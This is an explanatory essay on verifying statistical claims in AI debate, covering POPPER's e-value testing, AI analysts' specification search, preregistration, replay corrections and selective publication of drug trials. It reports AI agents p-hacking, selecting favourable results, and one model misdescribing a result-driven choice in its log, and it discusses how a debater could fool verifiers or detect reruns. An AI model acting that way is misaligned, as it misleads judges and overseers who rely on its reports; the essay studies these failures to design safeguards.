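POPPER starts from a hypothesis in ordinary language, such as "Gene ZAP70 regulates the production of interleukin-2". Interleukin-2 is a protein that immune cells use as a signal. A language model called the design agent picks something measurable that bears on the hypothesis, for example whether ZAP70 and genes linked to interleukin-2 tend to be active in the same tissues. It writes a null hypothesis, here that their activity is unrelated, then criticises and revises its proposal. Another model, the relevance checker, scores the proposal from 0.1 to 1, and if the score is low, the design agent starts again. An execution agent then writes and runs code to analyse the data and returns a p-value, the probability of getting data at least as extreme as those observed if the null hypothesis were true.

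The design agent receives this p-value and proposes another test. The process ends when the combined evidence is strong enough or the agents reach their limit, which was three or five tests in the main experiments. In principle, a test could be a simulation or a laboratory experiment, but Huang and colleagues tried only analyses of existing data.

The name refers to the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that scientists can refute a hypothesis but never prove it. The name is slightly misleading, because POPPER tries to refute the null hypothesis, not the hypothesis the user wants to check. A run can support the user's hypothesis or fail to support it, but can't refute it.

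### From p-values to a running total

POPPER converts each p-value into an *e-value*, a measure of evidence that is never negative and has an expected value of at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. The conversion for test *i* is

$$e_i = \kappa\,p_i^{\kappa-1}, \qquad 0<\kappa<1,$$

where κ is a constant. POPPER multiplies the e-values together and passes the hypothesis once their product *E* reaches 1/α, where α is the highest acceptable rate of false passes. Huang and colleagues set α to 0.1, so the product has to reach 10.

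Their published totals match κ = 0.5, which makes each e-value equal to 1/(2√*p*). A p-value of 0.25 then leaves the total unchanged, and a smaller one raises it. The worst possible p-value, 1, halves the total. The ZAP70 hypothesis passed after four rounds:

| Round | What the agents tested | p-value | e-value | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Whether ZAP70's protein binds to proteins in the interleukin-2 pathway | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
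| 2 | Whether ZAP70 and genes in that pathway are active in the same tissues | 0.0088 | 5.33 | 2.67 |
| 3 | Whether variants that alter ZAP70's activity also alter the pathway's | none (test failed) | 0.5 | 1.33 |
| 4 | Whether rare variants of ZAP70 go with immune traits related to interleukin-2 | 0.00047 | 23.06 | 30.7 |

The published total is 30.78, and the small difference comes from rounding in the p-values. The paper leaves the results of round 3 blank, but the program must have scored it 0.5 to reach that total, since skipping the round would have given about 61. In another published run, the program also entered a p-value of 1 for a test that the execution agent said it couldn't perform. According to the paper's description of the method, however, POPPER records failed tests and moves on without scoring them.

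ZAP70 passes either way, but the choice can matter. A score of 0.5 is the lowest any test can get, so entering it never helps a false claim. Skipping a test is safe only if its failure is unrelated to the result it would have given, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote. If a debater could label every test with a p-value above 0.25 a technical failure, the remaining e-values would average 2 even for a false claim.

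### Why POPPER can stop after any test

Imagine a gambler who starts with one dollar and stakes everything on each test in turn, with the e-value as the payout per dollar. If the null hypothesis is true, an exact p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. With κ = 0.5, the average payout is therefore

$$\int_0^1 \frac{1}{2\sqrt{p}}\,dp = 1.$$

Each bet is fair, so the gambler can't raise the average final amount above one dollar by choosing when to stop. If more than 10% of games ended with ten dollars or more, those games alone would bring the average above one dollar. A false claim therefore passes at most 10% of the time. For any α,

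$$P(E \ge 1/\alpha) \le \alpha.$$

An ordinary p-value has this kind of guarantee only for a single planned test. If a researcher runs up to five independent tests of a false claim and stops at the first p-value below 0.1, the claim passes 41% of the time (1 − 0.9<sup>5</sup>). Rechecking one growing dataset raises the false-pass rate less because the checks overlap, but five evenly spaced checks at the 5% level still pass a false claim about 14% of the time. Someone who could keep collecting data forever would eventually get a p-value below any fixed threshold. Such a researcher loses only time on each disappointing result, whereas a gambler with e-values has less money left for the next bet. *Optimizing Social Utility in Sequential Experiments* (2026) notes that combining p-values from successive or dependent tests usually requires special corrections.

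This flexibility makes it harder for true claims to pass. To reach a total of 10 in a single test, POPPER needs a p-value of 0.0025, compared with 0.1 for an ordinary test at the same level. Two tests with p-values of 0.025 each would also just reach 10.

The guarantee relies on three assumptions. The *implication* assumption is that if the main null hypothesis is true, the null hypothesis of every test is true as well. *Sequential information* means that each e-value still averages at most 1 given all the data from earlier rounds:

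$$\mathbb{E}[e_i \mid D_1,\ldots,D_{i-1}] \le 1.$$

To satisfy this, the agents have to choose each test without having seen the data it will use, including during training. *Optional stopping* requires that the decision to stop depend only on data the agents have already analysed.

### Measured errors and the comparison with experts

Huang and colleagues tested POPPER on two collections of hypotheses. The first contained 86 published findings from DiscoveryBench, in sociology, biology, the humanities, economics, engineering and research about science itself. The second contained claims that a particular gene regulates one of two immune proteins, interleukin-2 or interferon-gamma. For these claims, the agents could search 22 tables with about 85 million records. To create false claims, the researchers shuffled the data's columns, which destroyed any real relationship between them.

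The main experiments used Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For comparison, they also used the same model in the general-purpose agents ReAct, which alternates between reasoning and running code, and Self-Refine, which writes code and then revises it in response to its own criticism.

| Method | False passes, DiscoveryBench | False passes, interleukin-2 | Power, DiscoveryBench | Power, interleukin-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
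| POPPER | 10.3% | 8.2% | 63.8% | 58.0% |
| POPPER without relevance checker | 13.4% | 34.0% | 61.0% | 89.7% |
| POPPER with Fisher's method | 31.1% | 26.4% | 74.1% | 80.0% |
| Self-Refine | 11.7% | 10.0% | 47.6% | 18.3% |
| ReAct | 7.8% | 0% | 38.3% | 1.0% |

Fisher's method, an older way of combining p-values, assumes the tests are independent and doesn't account for stopping early. It passed more true claims than e-values did, but on DiscoveryBench it also passed three times as many false ones. On interleukin-2, POPPER had three times the power of Self-Refine at a similar rate of false passes. The interferon-gamma results were similar, with a false-pass rate of 8.5% and power of 59.1% for POPPER.

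POPPER's false-pass rates are higher than they should be, even where they look reassuring next to the 10% limit. That limit is very cautious. If all the p-values had been valid and κ was 0.5, three tests would have passed a false claim at most 1.5% of the time, and five tests at most 3.5%. The 10.3% rate on DiscoveryBench, with three tests, therefore suggests that many of the p-values were not valid. The limit left enough room for most of these errors, but not for those of a weaker model. Claude 3.5 Haiku passed 78% of the false interleukin-2 claims, while OpenAI's o1 passed 3.1%.

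POPPER may also pass false claims more often on real data than on shuffled data, because shuffling removes misleading patterns. In real data, for example, two genes can be active in the same tissues without either regulating the other.

Nine computational biologists and bioinformaticians each tested two interleukin-2 hypotheses using the same data as POPPER. They could look up programming and statistics but not the answer. POPPER finished 9.7 times as fast and ran 2.5 times as many statistical tests. Its error rates didn't differ significantly from the experts', but with only nine true and nine false hypotheses, one extra mistake would change either rate by 11 percentage points, so the study could easily have missed a large difference.

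### Mistakes in the published runs

Huang and colleagues collected 128 runs that reached the wrong conclusion and had o1 label the causes. People checked 30 of the labels and agreed with 93%. The most common problem was misinterpreting a p-value (35.9%), followed by tests too weak to be useful (28.1%), tests that broke the implication assumption (17.2%), and coding or methodological mistakes in running the test (8.6%). The researchers found only one case of invented data or results and no signs of p-hacking (manipulating the analysis to get a low p-value). But these agents were not rewarded for getting a false claim accepted, as a debater would be.

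One false pass concerned the gene RAB39A. The design agent proposed testing whether genetic variants near RAB39A affect immune traits related to interleukin-2. The execution agent instead tested whether the variants affect the activity of RAB39A itself in a type of white blood cell. They do, with a p-value of 2.8 × 10<sup>−13</sup>, which multiplied the evidence by more than 900,000. The p-value was so small that it brought the final total to about a million, although the test had no direct bearing on interleukin-2.

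Fa and Culjak (2026) use this run in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* to argue that reanalysing existing data isn't enough. They accept that POPPER shows AI agents can look for evidence against a claim, but want agents to design new experiments that distinguish between competing explanations. That seems right for the gene claims. Huang and colleagues took their list of true claims from a laboratory study that raised or lowered the activity of genes in human immune cells, which tests what a gene regulates much more directly than anything in POPPER's tables.

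Newer models also choose unsuitable tests. *Fisher-R1* (2026), which introduces a benchmark of 425 hypothesis-testing tasks, gives an example in which GPT-5.4 noticed outliers in some data but still used linear regression, which led to a false discovery. Converting the p-value from an unsuitable test into an e-value doesn't correct the error.

### When a debater designs the tests

A debater who designs the tests can get a false claim accepted by choosing an implication that would hold even if the claim were false. Many genes are active mainly in immune tissue for reasons unrelated to interleukin-2. If Alice falsely claims that one of them regulates interleukin-2, she can propose testing whether it is more active in immune tissue than elsewhere. It is, so the p-value is tiny and her claim passes. Every calculation is correct, but the test violates the implication assumption.

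POPPER's agents made this mistake without any incentive to cheat. In a run on the gene LCP2, which the paper presents as a success, the total was 0.41 after three tests. The agents then found that LCP2 is more active in immune tissue, with a p-value of 0.00008. This raised the total to 22.7, and the hypothesis passed. In the RAB39A run, the design agent considered the same kind of test but rejected it because the gene could be active in immune tissue for other reasons.

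The relevance checker isn't well suited to catching this because it is instructed to rate how strongly a test would support or refute the hypothesis, not whether the test could come out positive if the hypothesis were false. It gave the LCP2 test a score of 0.8, even though it noted in its explanation that the gene might be active in these cells without regulating interleukin-2. It was also somewhat lenient overall, rating about 85% of a sample of proposed tests as strongly relevant, compared with 77% for human raters. The checker still helps, since removing it quadrupled false passes on interleukin-2.

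In a debate, Bob could object that Alice's test might succeed even if her claim were false. POPPER has no such opponent, so its results don't show how well such objections would work.

Alice could also look at the data before proposing a test. Suppose she privately tries 1,000 independent comparisons on data that contain only noise. There is a 92% chance that at least one has a p-value of 0.0025 or less, which is low enough to pass POPPER's threshold in a single round. If she presents only that comparison, the verifier sees one test that appears well chosen. This is a simple form of the problem with running multiple analyses of one dataset.

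POPPER tries to prevent this by showing the design agent only descriptions of the data, such as column names. That does little if the model saw the data in training, which is possible because many scientific datasets are public. Huang and colleagues recommend using data that the model is unlikely to have seen. Data collected after both sides agree on the test would be safer still but would take longer to get.

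Reusing data between rounds is a subtler problem. In a run on the gene GRAP2, all four tests used the same table of gene activity in different tissues, and three measured the correlation between GRAP2 and interleukin-2 in slightly different ways. A low p-value in the first round made low p-values likely in the others, so the later e-values no longer averaged at most 1 given the earlier data. The total reached 20.9, but the first test alone would have given only 2.8. According to the benchmark, GRAP2 does regulate interleukin-2, so the verdict was right, but the total greatly overstated the evidence. A debater could likewise count one chance correlation several times, and Bob would need to notice that the tests overlapped.

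### Why a claim that fails the test may still be true

POPPER failed to pass 42% of the true interleukin-2 claims. If a judge thinks a claim of this kind has a 50% chance of being true, a failure to pass lowers that chance to about 31%, which is far from refuting the claim.

POPPER's summaries blur the difference, because it instructs the summarising agent to output "False" whenever the tests fail to reject the null hypothesis, even if the agent believes the hypothesis is true. This would be a poor rule for a debate, because if Alice said that a gene regulates interleukin-2 and Bob denied it, Bob would win whenever the data were too sparse to show anything. With o1 as the model, POPPER's power on the interleukin-2 claims was only 34%, too low for training to reward debaters who defend true claims.

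If a claim has a 10% prior probability of being true, passing POPPER raises that probability to 44% at the rates measured on interleukin-2, compared with 64% in the earlier example of a standard test. To limit false passes across many hypotheses, Huang and colleagues suggest using e-values to control the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of passes that are false. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026) uses this approach to find failures in AI models. *E-valuator* (2025) applies sequential testing to the verifiers that check AI agents' work.

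To treat both debaters fairly, the verifier could run a separate test for each side. The debaters would first have to specify the effect size in dispute, because no experiment can show that an effect is exactly zero. Suppose Alice claims that switching off a gene cuts interleukin-2 production by at least 20%, and Bob says the cut is smaller. If an experiment estimates the cut at between 1% and 6%, the data support Bob. If the estimate is between 5% and 40%, neither side has shown its claim, and the judge should call the dispute undecided.

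The other option is for each side to state a precise prediction. Suppose Alice says a new training method has reduced an agent's rate of cheating to 10%, and Bob says the rate is still 20%. The verifier starts with a total of 1 and watches the agent perform a series of independent tasks. After each task, it multiplies the total by the probability of the result under Alice's prediction divided by its probability under Bob's. The total halves if the agent cheats (0.10/0.20) and rises by 12.5% if it doesn't (0.90/0.80). Alice wins if the total reaches 10, and Bob wins if it falls to 0.1.

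If Bob's prediction is correct, each ratio is an e-value with an average of exactly 1, so Alice wins at most 10% of the time. If Alice's is correct, the same is true of the inverse ratio, so Bob wins at most 10% of the time. Either way, the verifier needs about 50 tasks on average. But if the true rate is 15%, neither prediction is right and either debater could win.

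## AI analysts who reach opposite conclusions from the same data

Sequential e-values let a researcher stop testing at any point, but they don't help if a debater privately tries several analyses of the same data and reports the one that suits its claim. Statisticians call this *specification search*. Each analysis may be reasonable, so the one the debater reports can pass any check of its methods and still mislead the judge.

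Human researchers reach conflicting results even when nobody asks them for a particular answer. In 2022 Nate Breznau and colleagues reported that 73 teams had used the same survey data to study whether immigration reduces public support for welfare programmes. The teams' estimates ranged from large negative effects to large positive ones. George Borjas and Breznau later compared 42 teams that had stated their views on immigration and found that the teams' results tended to match those views, as Miao, Pritchard and Zou recount in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026).

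### Twenty tries at one claim

Suppose Alice claims that a new training method makes a coding agent cheat less, when in fact it makes no difference. If she runs 20 independent tests at the 5% level and reports any that passes, her chance of at least one false pass is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64.$$

Suppose also that 10% of claims like this are true, and that Alice always finds an effect when there is one. Out of a thousand claims, all 100 true ones pass, but so do about 577 of the 900 false ones:

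$$P(\text{true} \mid \text{reported pass}) = \frac{0.10}{0.10 + 0.90 \times 0.64} \approx 0.15.$$

The reported pass raises the probability that the claim is true from 10% to only 15%. A pass on a single planned test that never missed a true effect would have raised it to 69%.

Analyses of one dataset are rarely independent. Two regressions that differ only in whether they control for age will usually agree, so running both gives Alice little more than one try. The table shows the effect of this correlation for 20 analyses, assuming the test statistics are normally distributed and every pair has the same correlation.

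| Correlation between analyses | Chance of at least one false pass | Chance that a reported pass is true |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64% | 15% |
| 0.5 | 42% | 21% |
| 0.9 | 16% | 42% |
| 1 | 5% | 69% |

Overlap between analyses therefore makes a search less dangerous, but an AI agent can run far more than 20 analyses. A judge who sees only the winning result doesn't know how many were run or how closely related they were.

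### The same data under different instructions

Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, ran 4,946 analyses with agents based on two of Anthropic's Claude models and two of Alibaba's Qwen models. Each agent received one of three datasets, a hypothesis and the exact quantity to estimate. The agents chose everything else, including how to clean the data and which variables to control for. For the dataset drawn from American election surveys, the hypothesis was that people who watch more television news have policy views that better match their declared ideology. Even among the analyses that passed an audit, some found a positive effect and others a negative one.

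The researchers also varied the instructions, telling some agents that the hypothesis was implausible, some that it was plausible, and others to look for analyses that supported it. The most aggressive instructions openly encouraged p-hacking. The share of agents that called the hypothesis supported was 34 to 66 percentage points higher under these instructions than under the most sceptical ones, depending on the dataset. Merely calling the hypothesis plausible had a modest effect.

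Miao, Pritchard and Zou got a larger effect from beliefs alone. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents opposing views on four questions, such as whether immigration undermines support for welfare, with 20 agents for each view. No agent was told to reach a particular result. Each agent ran ten rounds of ten analyses, then picked one of the hundred as its main finding. This took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68.

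In the first round, agents with opposing beliefs got nearly the same results. Their results diverged over the next nine rounds because the agents used earlier results to decide what to try next. When simple regressions suggested that immigration reduces support for welfare, an anti-immigration agent accepted this as a consistent pattern, while a pro-immigration agent attributed it to differences between countries and added controls for them. The gap between the agents' results widened again when they chose their final analyses. On the immigration question, it reached 72% of the gap between human teams with opposing views. Some gap remained even after the researchers shuffled the immigration figures among countries, which removed any real relationship.

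If debaters behave like this, making Alice report a random analysis from her own list wouldn't be enough, because the list would be biased towards her claim.

The effect of assigned beliefs may not persist in newer models. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) reproduced it on the immigration data with Claude Sonnet 4.6, but it disappeared with the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna. None of the newer agents assigned pro- or anti-immigration views reported a significant result that supported those views. The same models did select favourable results when the researchers asked for something impressive, which is closer to a debater's situation.

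### Asking for a compelling finding

Gunsilius and colleagues simulated trials of a job-support programme that had no effect on any outcome. They asked AI agents for one "compelling, defensible finding" from each dataset. The reported finding was statistically significant 98% of the time for GPT-6-Luna, 88% for GPT-6.1-Sol, 74% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 54% for Claude Opus 5.5. The agents could choose among nine outcomes, such as earnings and health, each measured twice, and could also restrict the sample. A debater with a fixed leaf claim would have fewer options, so its false claims would probably pass the test less often.

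Gunsilius and colleagues also tried a narrower question using data from David Card and Alan Krueger's well-known 1994 study, which compared fast-food restaurants in New Jersey, where the minimum wage had risen, with restaurants in Pennsylvania, where it had not. The researchers asked GPT-6-Luna for the most statistically compelling result on employment, then repeated the request on 3,000 random subsets of the restaurants. The reported p-values bunched just below 0.05. Nothing in the data makes 0.049 more likely than 0.051, so the bunching suggests that the agent often changed its analysis until the result became significant. It could, for example, count employees by head or convert part-time staff into full-time equivalents. The agent chose each of the main employment measures at least twice as often when that measure gave the most significant result.

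Claude Sonnet 5.5 showed no such selection on this task. It was about equally likely to choose its original analysis whether or not the result looked favourable. In one run it wrote that it would not lead with the smallest p-value from about 30 looks at the data. Because it mentioned the original paper in 18.7% of its logs, the researchers disguised the data and repeated the test, and the result was almost the same. They warn against concluding that Claude models resist selection in general, since Sonnet and Opus often reported false findings in the simulated trials.

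Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues (2026) report similar behaviour at Meta in *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale*. They describe an agent that helps staff with A/B tests, which compare two versions of a product on randomly chosen users. Fixed code calculates every number in the agent's reports, so the model can't get the arithmetic wrong, but it can still choose what to calculate. In a number of sessions it recommended p-hacking, for instance by dropping days with unfavourable results. Some users had encouraged this, including one who asked whether any seven-day period had a significant result. Daley and colleagues also cite Asher and colleagues (2026), who found that rewording a request can get coding agents to p-hack when they would otherwise refuse.

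### Why reviewers miss the selection

Reviewers approved most of these analyses. An AI reviewer found no major error in 137 of the 160 final analyses by Miao and colleagues' agents. Human experts checked 40 of them, and a majority approved 31. In the minimum-wage study, GPT-6.1-Sol judged 98.5% of GPT-6-Luna's analyses to be sound, and the figure rose to 99.5% after Claude Opus 5.5 checked those verdicts.

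The reviewers may well have been right about each analysis. Alice might run one regression and report it. In another debate, she might run 19 others before arriving at the same regression. The two reports are identical, so a reviewer who sees only the report has to give the same verdict on both. Yet the first procedure passes false claims 5% of the time and the second up to 64%. Better statistical knowledge wouldn't help the reviewer tell them apart, because the second report leaves out the other 19 regressions.

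Bertran and colleagues' AI auditor, which could read the whole transcript of each run, rejected more than half of the runs whose instructions encouraged a search for support, compared with 21% to 23% of the others. The audit reduced the differences between instructions but didn't eliminate them.

Transcripts can also mislead. In one of Gunsilius and colleagues' experiments, GPT-6-Luna played an assistant at a pro-immigration think tank. It ran the same regression on six attitudes to welfare and chose the one with "the clearest negative estimate". In its log, it described the comparison as a "breadth check, not a result-driven decision to stop or change the model". When the researchers reran the model on subsets of the data, it was 2.4 times as likely to choose that analysis when the result looked favourable as it was overall.

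### Preregistration when a model can be rerun

The standard remedy is *preregistration*, in which researchers publicly record the hypothesis, data and analysis before they see any results. In a debate, Alice and Bob would agree on an analysis and the verifier would run it once. With only one result, neither debater could select a favorable one, so a valid 5% test would again pass false claims 5% of the time. Meta uses a version of this rule. Its staff may look at any data when searching for a fault, but they should base product launch decisions on measures, success criteria and a duration fixed before the test began.

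The record of an analysis has to cover nearly every choice the agent makes. Bertran and colleagues fixed the quantity to estimate, and their agents still disagreed. Miao and colleagues also fixed the immigration measure and the welfare score, and agents with opposing beliefs still reached different results.

The timing of preregistration also matters. Before a clinical trial begins, nobody can know which analysis will favour the drug, because the results don't exist yet. But if the data already exist, Alice can run a hundred analyses in 15 minutes and then preregister the most favourable one. The preregistration would be accurately dated but wouldn't show what she had already tried.

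Rerunning is an even greater problem when an AI model produces the data. Suppose a researcher asks a model to read people's food diaries and say on which of two days they ate fewer calories. The researcher can keep rewording the request until the answers support a diet programme, then preregister that wording. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose that researchers develop the procedure on existing models but register it for a model that doesn't exist yet. The registration states which future models are eligible, and the result comes from the first of these to be released.

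They tested this on 20 models from four companies with 11 combinations of wording and settings. One task was to estimate how many peer reviews from 2020 were written by AI, where the true share should be zero. The other used food diaries in which the second day was lower in calories about half the time. Combinations that produced a false effect on one model failed to produce one on the next in 73.9% of cases for the reviews and 72.7% for the diaries. Thomas and colleagues also preregistered their own study, and six of the seven combinations that had produced a false effect on the previous model did not do so on the first eligible new one.

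More than a quarter of the manipulations carried over to the next model. When the eligible models all came from one company, the protocol still blocked at least half. The study counted quite small errors as false effects. For the diaries, an error counted if the model picked the second day 53% of the time, although a significant result with 100 pairs would have required 59%. The protocol might protect better or worse against errors large enough to be statistically significant.

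Waiting for a new model protects against tuning the model that makes the measurements, but it doesn't help if the data are employment figures and AI only analyses them. If Alice has found a regression that gives the answer she wants, any future model that runs it on the same figures will get the same answer.

### Reporting the whole spread

A verifier could instead run all the reasonable analyses and show the judge all the results. Bertran and colleagues recommend this for any analysis by AI, and they also recommend publishing the AI's exact instructions. Running so many analyses used to require dozens of research teams, but Miao and colleagues did it for the immigration question for about $100. They collected 4,392 analyses that had passed AI review, from agents with opposing beliefs and agents with none. About 71% of the estimates were negative. Estimates tended to be negative when the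 analysis used the number of immigrants already living in a country and positive when it used the number arriving.

Miao and colleagues use this spread to calculate an *m-value*, which measures how unusual a reported result is among the analyses someone could have reported. If *t* is the reported result and *T* is the result of an analysis drawn from the collection, then

$$m = 2\min\{P(T \le t),\; P(T \ge t)\}.$$

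A small m-value means few other analyses gave a result as extreme in the same direction. One human team found a very strong negative effect of immigration, with a tiny p-value, but its m-value was 0.03. The middle 95% of the AI agents' results ranged from strongly negative to significantly positive. If a debate depended on this question, the judge would have good reason to call it undecided.

The m-value depends on which analyses are in the collection, so a debater could try to influence which ones are included. Suppose 20 analyses out of 1,000 are at least as extreme as Alice's, so her m-value is 0.04. If she gets another 100 like hers into the collection, it rises to 0.22, and her result no longer looks unusual. Bob could do the opposite. Alice and Bob would then argue about which analyses count as reasonable, and a majority wouldn't settle that, because most of the analyses could share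 a flaw.

A result can also look ordinary even though the analyst selected it. In the think-tank experiment, GPT-6-Luna's chosen result had an m-value of 0.23, but rerunning the agent gave clear evidence of selection. The m-value measures how a result compares with the alternatives, not whether the analyst would have reported the same analysis if the result had been disappointing.

### Held-out data

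The verifier could also withhold part of the data from both debaters from the start. Alice can search the rest as much as she likes, but must then name one analysis, which the verifier runs once on the withheld part. A result she found by luck in the first part is unlikely to recur in the second. In Gunsilius and colleagues' simulations, agents' chosen programs gave significant results on 4.1% to 5.9% of new datasets with no effect. In the example with 20 tries, passing a second test with 80% power on fresh data would raise the probability that Alice's claim is true from 15% to about 73%.

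Splitting the data this way requires more of it. A test with 80% power on the full dataset has only about 51% on half of it, so a true claim could fail nearly half the time. The held-out part loses its value if debaters can test against it repeatedly, because they can then fit their analyses to its chance patterns too. As with POPPER, holding out data gives little protection if the model saw the data in training.

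Held-out data protect against chance findings, but some conflicting results aren't due to chance. If support for welfare tends to be lower in countries with more immigrants but higher in countries with more new arrivals, both patterns may appear again in the held-out half. Alice and Bob would then each win with their own measure, and the judge would still have to decide which measure fits the claim.

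### Replaying the analyst

Gunsilius and colleagues propose a correction that uses all the data and takes advantage of the fact that an AI agent can start again with no memory of its first attempt. They draw many random subsets of the data and run the agent's chosen analysis on each. This sorts the subsets into favourable ones, where the p-value is at least as low as the one the agent reported, and unfavourable ones. They then give the agent some subsets of each kind and see how often it chooses the same analysis again. If *p* is the reported p-value, and *a*<sub>1</sub> and *a*<sub>0</sub> are the shares of favourable and unfavourable subsets on which it does so, the corrected value is

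$$p_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{p\,a_1}{p\,a_1 + (1-p)\,a_0}.$$

If the agent is equally likely to choose the analysis on favourable and unfavourable subsets, the correction leaves the p-value unchanged. In the minimum-wage study, GPT-6-Luna chose its original analysis on 12.6% of favourable subsets and 7.2% of unfavourable ones, so the correction raised the p-value from 0.025 to 0.043. In the simulated trials with no effect, the correction reduced GPT-6-Luna's false passes from 98% to 5.1%, but it required 640 reruns per analysis. With a moderate true effect and 240 reruns, the corrected test had about 50% power, compared with 79% for a test planned in advance.

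The method assumes that the agent describes its analysis accurately and receives the same instructions every time. Gunsilius and colleagues made sure nothing in the agent's workspace revealed that it was in a rerun. This precaution would matter more with a debater, because a debater that recognised the reruns could win by choosing the same analysis regardless of the results.

### An opponent who runs the missing analyses

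Debate adds an opponent who wants to find whatever Alice left out. If she reports only the regression that uses the number of immigrants living in each country, Bob can rerun it with the number arriving and show the judge that the sign changes. He doesn't need to prove that she searched, and his search takes as little effort as hers. The judge then has to decide which measure fits the leaf claim, which seems a better use of human judgment than checking whether one regression is technically sound.

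Bob can select analyses too. If Alice's claim is true and each of 20 independent analyses has 80% power, the chance that all 20 support her claim is only about 1%, so Bob can nearly always find one that doesn't. If a single failed analysis were enough to win, honest debaters would often lose. The judge has to weigh Bob's example against the other analyses and ask why it came out differently.

A complete log of each debater's analyses would help, because anyone could see which ones the debater had left out. Miao and colleagues' agents kept such a log. The verifier could require both debaters to work on its computer and keep the logs, though this would fail if either had another copy of the data to analyze elsewhere. Neither Miao's team nor Gunsilius's had an opponent use such logs to challenge a result.

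Even with a complete log, the judge can't rely on adjusting for the number of analyses. On the minimum-wage data, GPT-6.1-Sol counted 26 analyses and applied a standard correction, which raised its p-value from 0.027 to 0.70. On subsets of the same data, its count ranged from 6 to 194. The replay method, which adjusts for how much the agent's choice depended on the results, gave a p-value of 0.053. The standard correction could therefore make an honest debater lose because it had checked its result in 25 closely related ways.

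## Interested parties who choose which experiments are run or shown

A debater can mislead a judge even if every experiment it cites is sound and correctly analysed, because it can leave out experiments whose results hurt its case. For antidepressants, researchers can measure how much this matters by comparing the trials published in medical journals with the full set seen by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether a drug may be sold.

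### Antidepressant trials that doctors never saw

*Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (2008) compares the FDA's records of trials of 12 antidepressants with the published versions. Each trial tested the claim that a drug works better than a placebo. The records covered 74 trials with 12,564 patients, and the FDA judged that 38 of the trials (51%) supported the claim. Journals published 37 of these. Of the 36 trials with negative or questionable results, 22 were not published and 11 were published in a form that conveyed a positive result. As a result, 48 of the 51 published trials (94%) appeared to support the claim.

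The published trials made the drugs look 32% more effective overall than the full set did, and 69% more effective in the worst case. The study couldn't establish whether companies and researchers didn't submit the unfavorable results or journals turned them down.

Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison for 30 trials of four newer antidepressants. The journals reported all 15 positive trials as positive. They reported 47% of the negative trials as negative, up from 11% (on a slightly different count from the 2008 one). Most of the remaining gap came from one drug, vilazodone. Of its seven placebo-controlled trials, the journals published the two positive ones and none of the five negative ones. Its effect size, the average difference between drug and placebo in standard deviations, was 0.28 in the journals and 0.16 in the FDA's records. This difference almost disappears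 if one counts only the doses that the FDA clearly approved. But the FDA approves the doses that did well in trials, so that comparison leaves out many of the bad results too.

The FDA could see the failures because companies must send it the plan for each trial before the trial begins, so they can't later hide the trial or switch to a more flattering outcome. Public registries are supposed to give everyone else the same protection, but Turner and colleagues report that US authorities had left more than $5 billion in fines for missing results uncollected. Turner and colleagues also favour Registered Reports, in which a journal decides whether to publish a study before anyone runs it.

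In a debate, the verifier could take the FDA's role by running every experiment itself, or by refusing to consider any it hadn't registered in advance. Neither debater could then hide a result. They could still choose which experiments to propose, and that alone can mislead a judge who sees every result.

### The prosecutor's investigation

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows this with an invented trial. A judge knows that 30% of defendants are guilty, and she convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor wants a conviction regardless of guilt. He chooses which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to order, but the law requires him to report the full outcome, and the judge knows exactly how he designed the investigation.

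With no investigation, the judge acquits everyone. With a perfect investigation, she would convict the 30 defendants out of 100 who are guilty. The prosecutor can double the number of convictions by choosing an investigation that implicates all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. The judge correctly calculates that an implicated defendant has a 50% chance of being guilty, so she convicts all 60.

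She reasons correctly but gains nothing from the investigation. She reaches the right verdict for 70 defendants out of 100 (30 convictions and 40 acquittals), the same number as if she had acquitted everyone without looking at any evidence.

The prosecutor can't do better than 60%. If the judge convicts only when the probability of guilt is at least *t*, then at least a fraction *t* of the people she convicts must be guilty, and there are only so many guilty people:

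$$P(\text{convict}) \le \frac{P(\text{guilty})}{t} = \frac{0.3}{0.5} = 0.6.$$

A judge could defend against this by committing in advance to a demanding standard, which gives an interested party a reason to choose a better test. If the judge will convict only when at least 90% sure of guilt, then by the same formula the prosecutor can get at most 33 convictions per 100 defendants, and his best investigation implicates only about 5% of the innocent ones.

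In a debate, Alice might choose the set of tasks used to test whether a new training method makes a coding agent cheat less. Suppose 10% of such claims are true, and the judge rules for Alice if the test results make her claim at least 50% likely to be true. Her ideal set of tasks would pass every true claim and one in nine false ones, so she would win 20% of her debates, twice as often as she is right. She is unlikely to find tasks that do exactly this, so 20% is a ceiling, but even without exact control she would have reason to prefer a lax test to a strict one.

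Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the judge understands the investigation. A judge who thought that the prosecutor's test rarely implicated innocent people would be much easier to persuade, and might convict even if the prosecutor had designed a worse test.

### When a rival brings out the missing evidence

The economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts asked in 1986 when a decision-maker can rely on people who have an interest in the decision. Sometimes she can, even without a rival to challenge them. If a judge knows that a company has run seven trials and it shows her two, she can assume that the other five went badly. A company with three good trials will therefore show all three, and the same reasoning applies to any number of good trials, so only bad trials stay hidden. Doctors reading about vilazodone couldn't reason this way unless they knew that the other five trials existed.

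A judge who doesn't know what evidence is missing can still reach the right decision if the interested parties' aims are sufficiently opposed. Anything Alice leaves out because it hurts her case helps Bob's, so he will show it. This works only if Bob has the evidence and the judge can check that it is genuine.

Milgrom and Roberts studied parties who already had their evidence. In *Competition in Persuasion*, Gentzkow and Kamenica (2017) study rivals who, like the prosecutor, choose what to find out. Competition doesn't always give the judge more information than collusion would. They show that it is guaranteed to give at least as much if, roughly, the tests available to each side let it add any further evidence it likes to what the other has produced.

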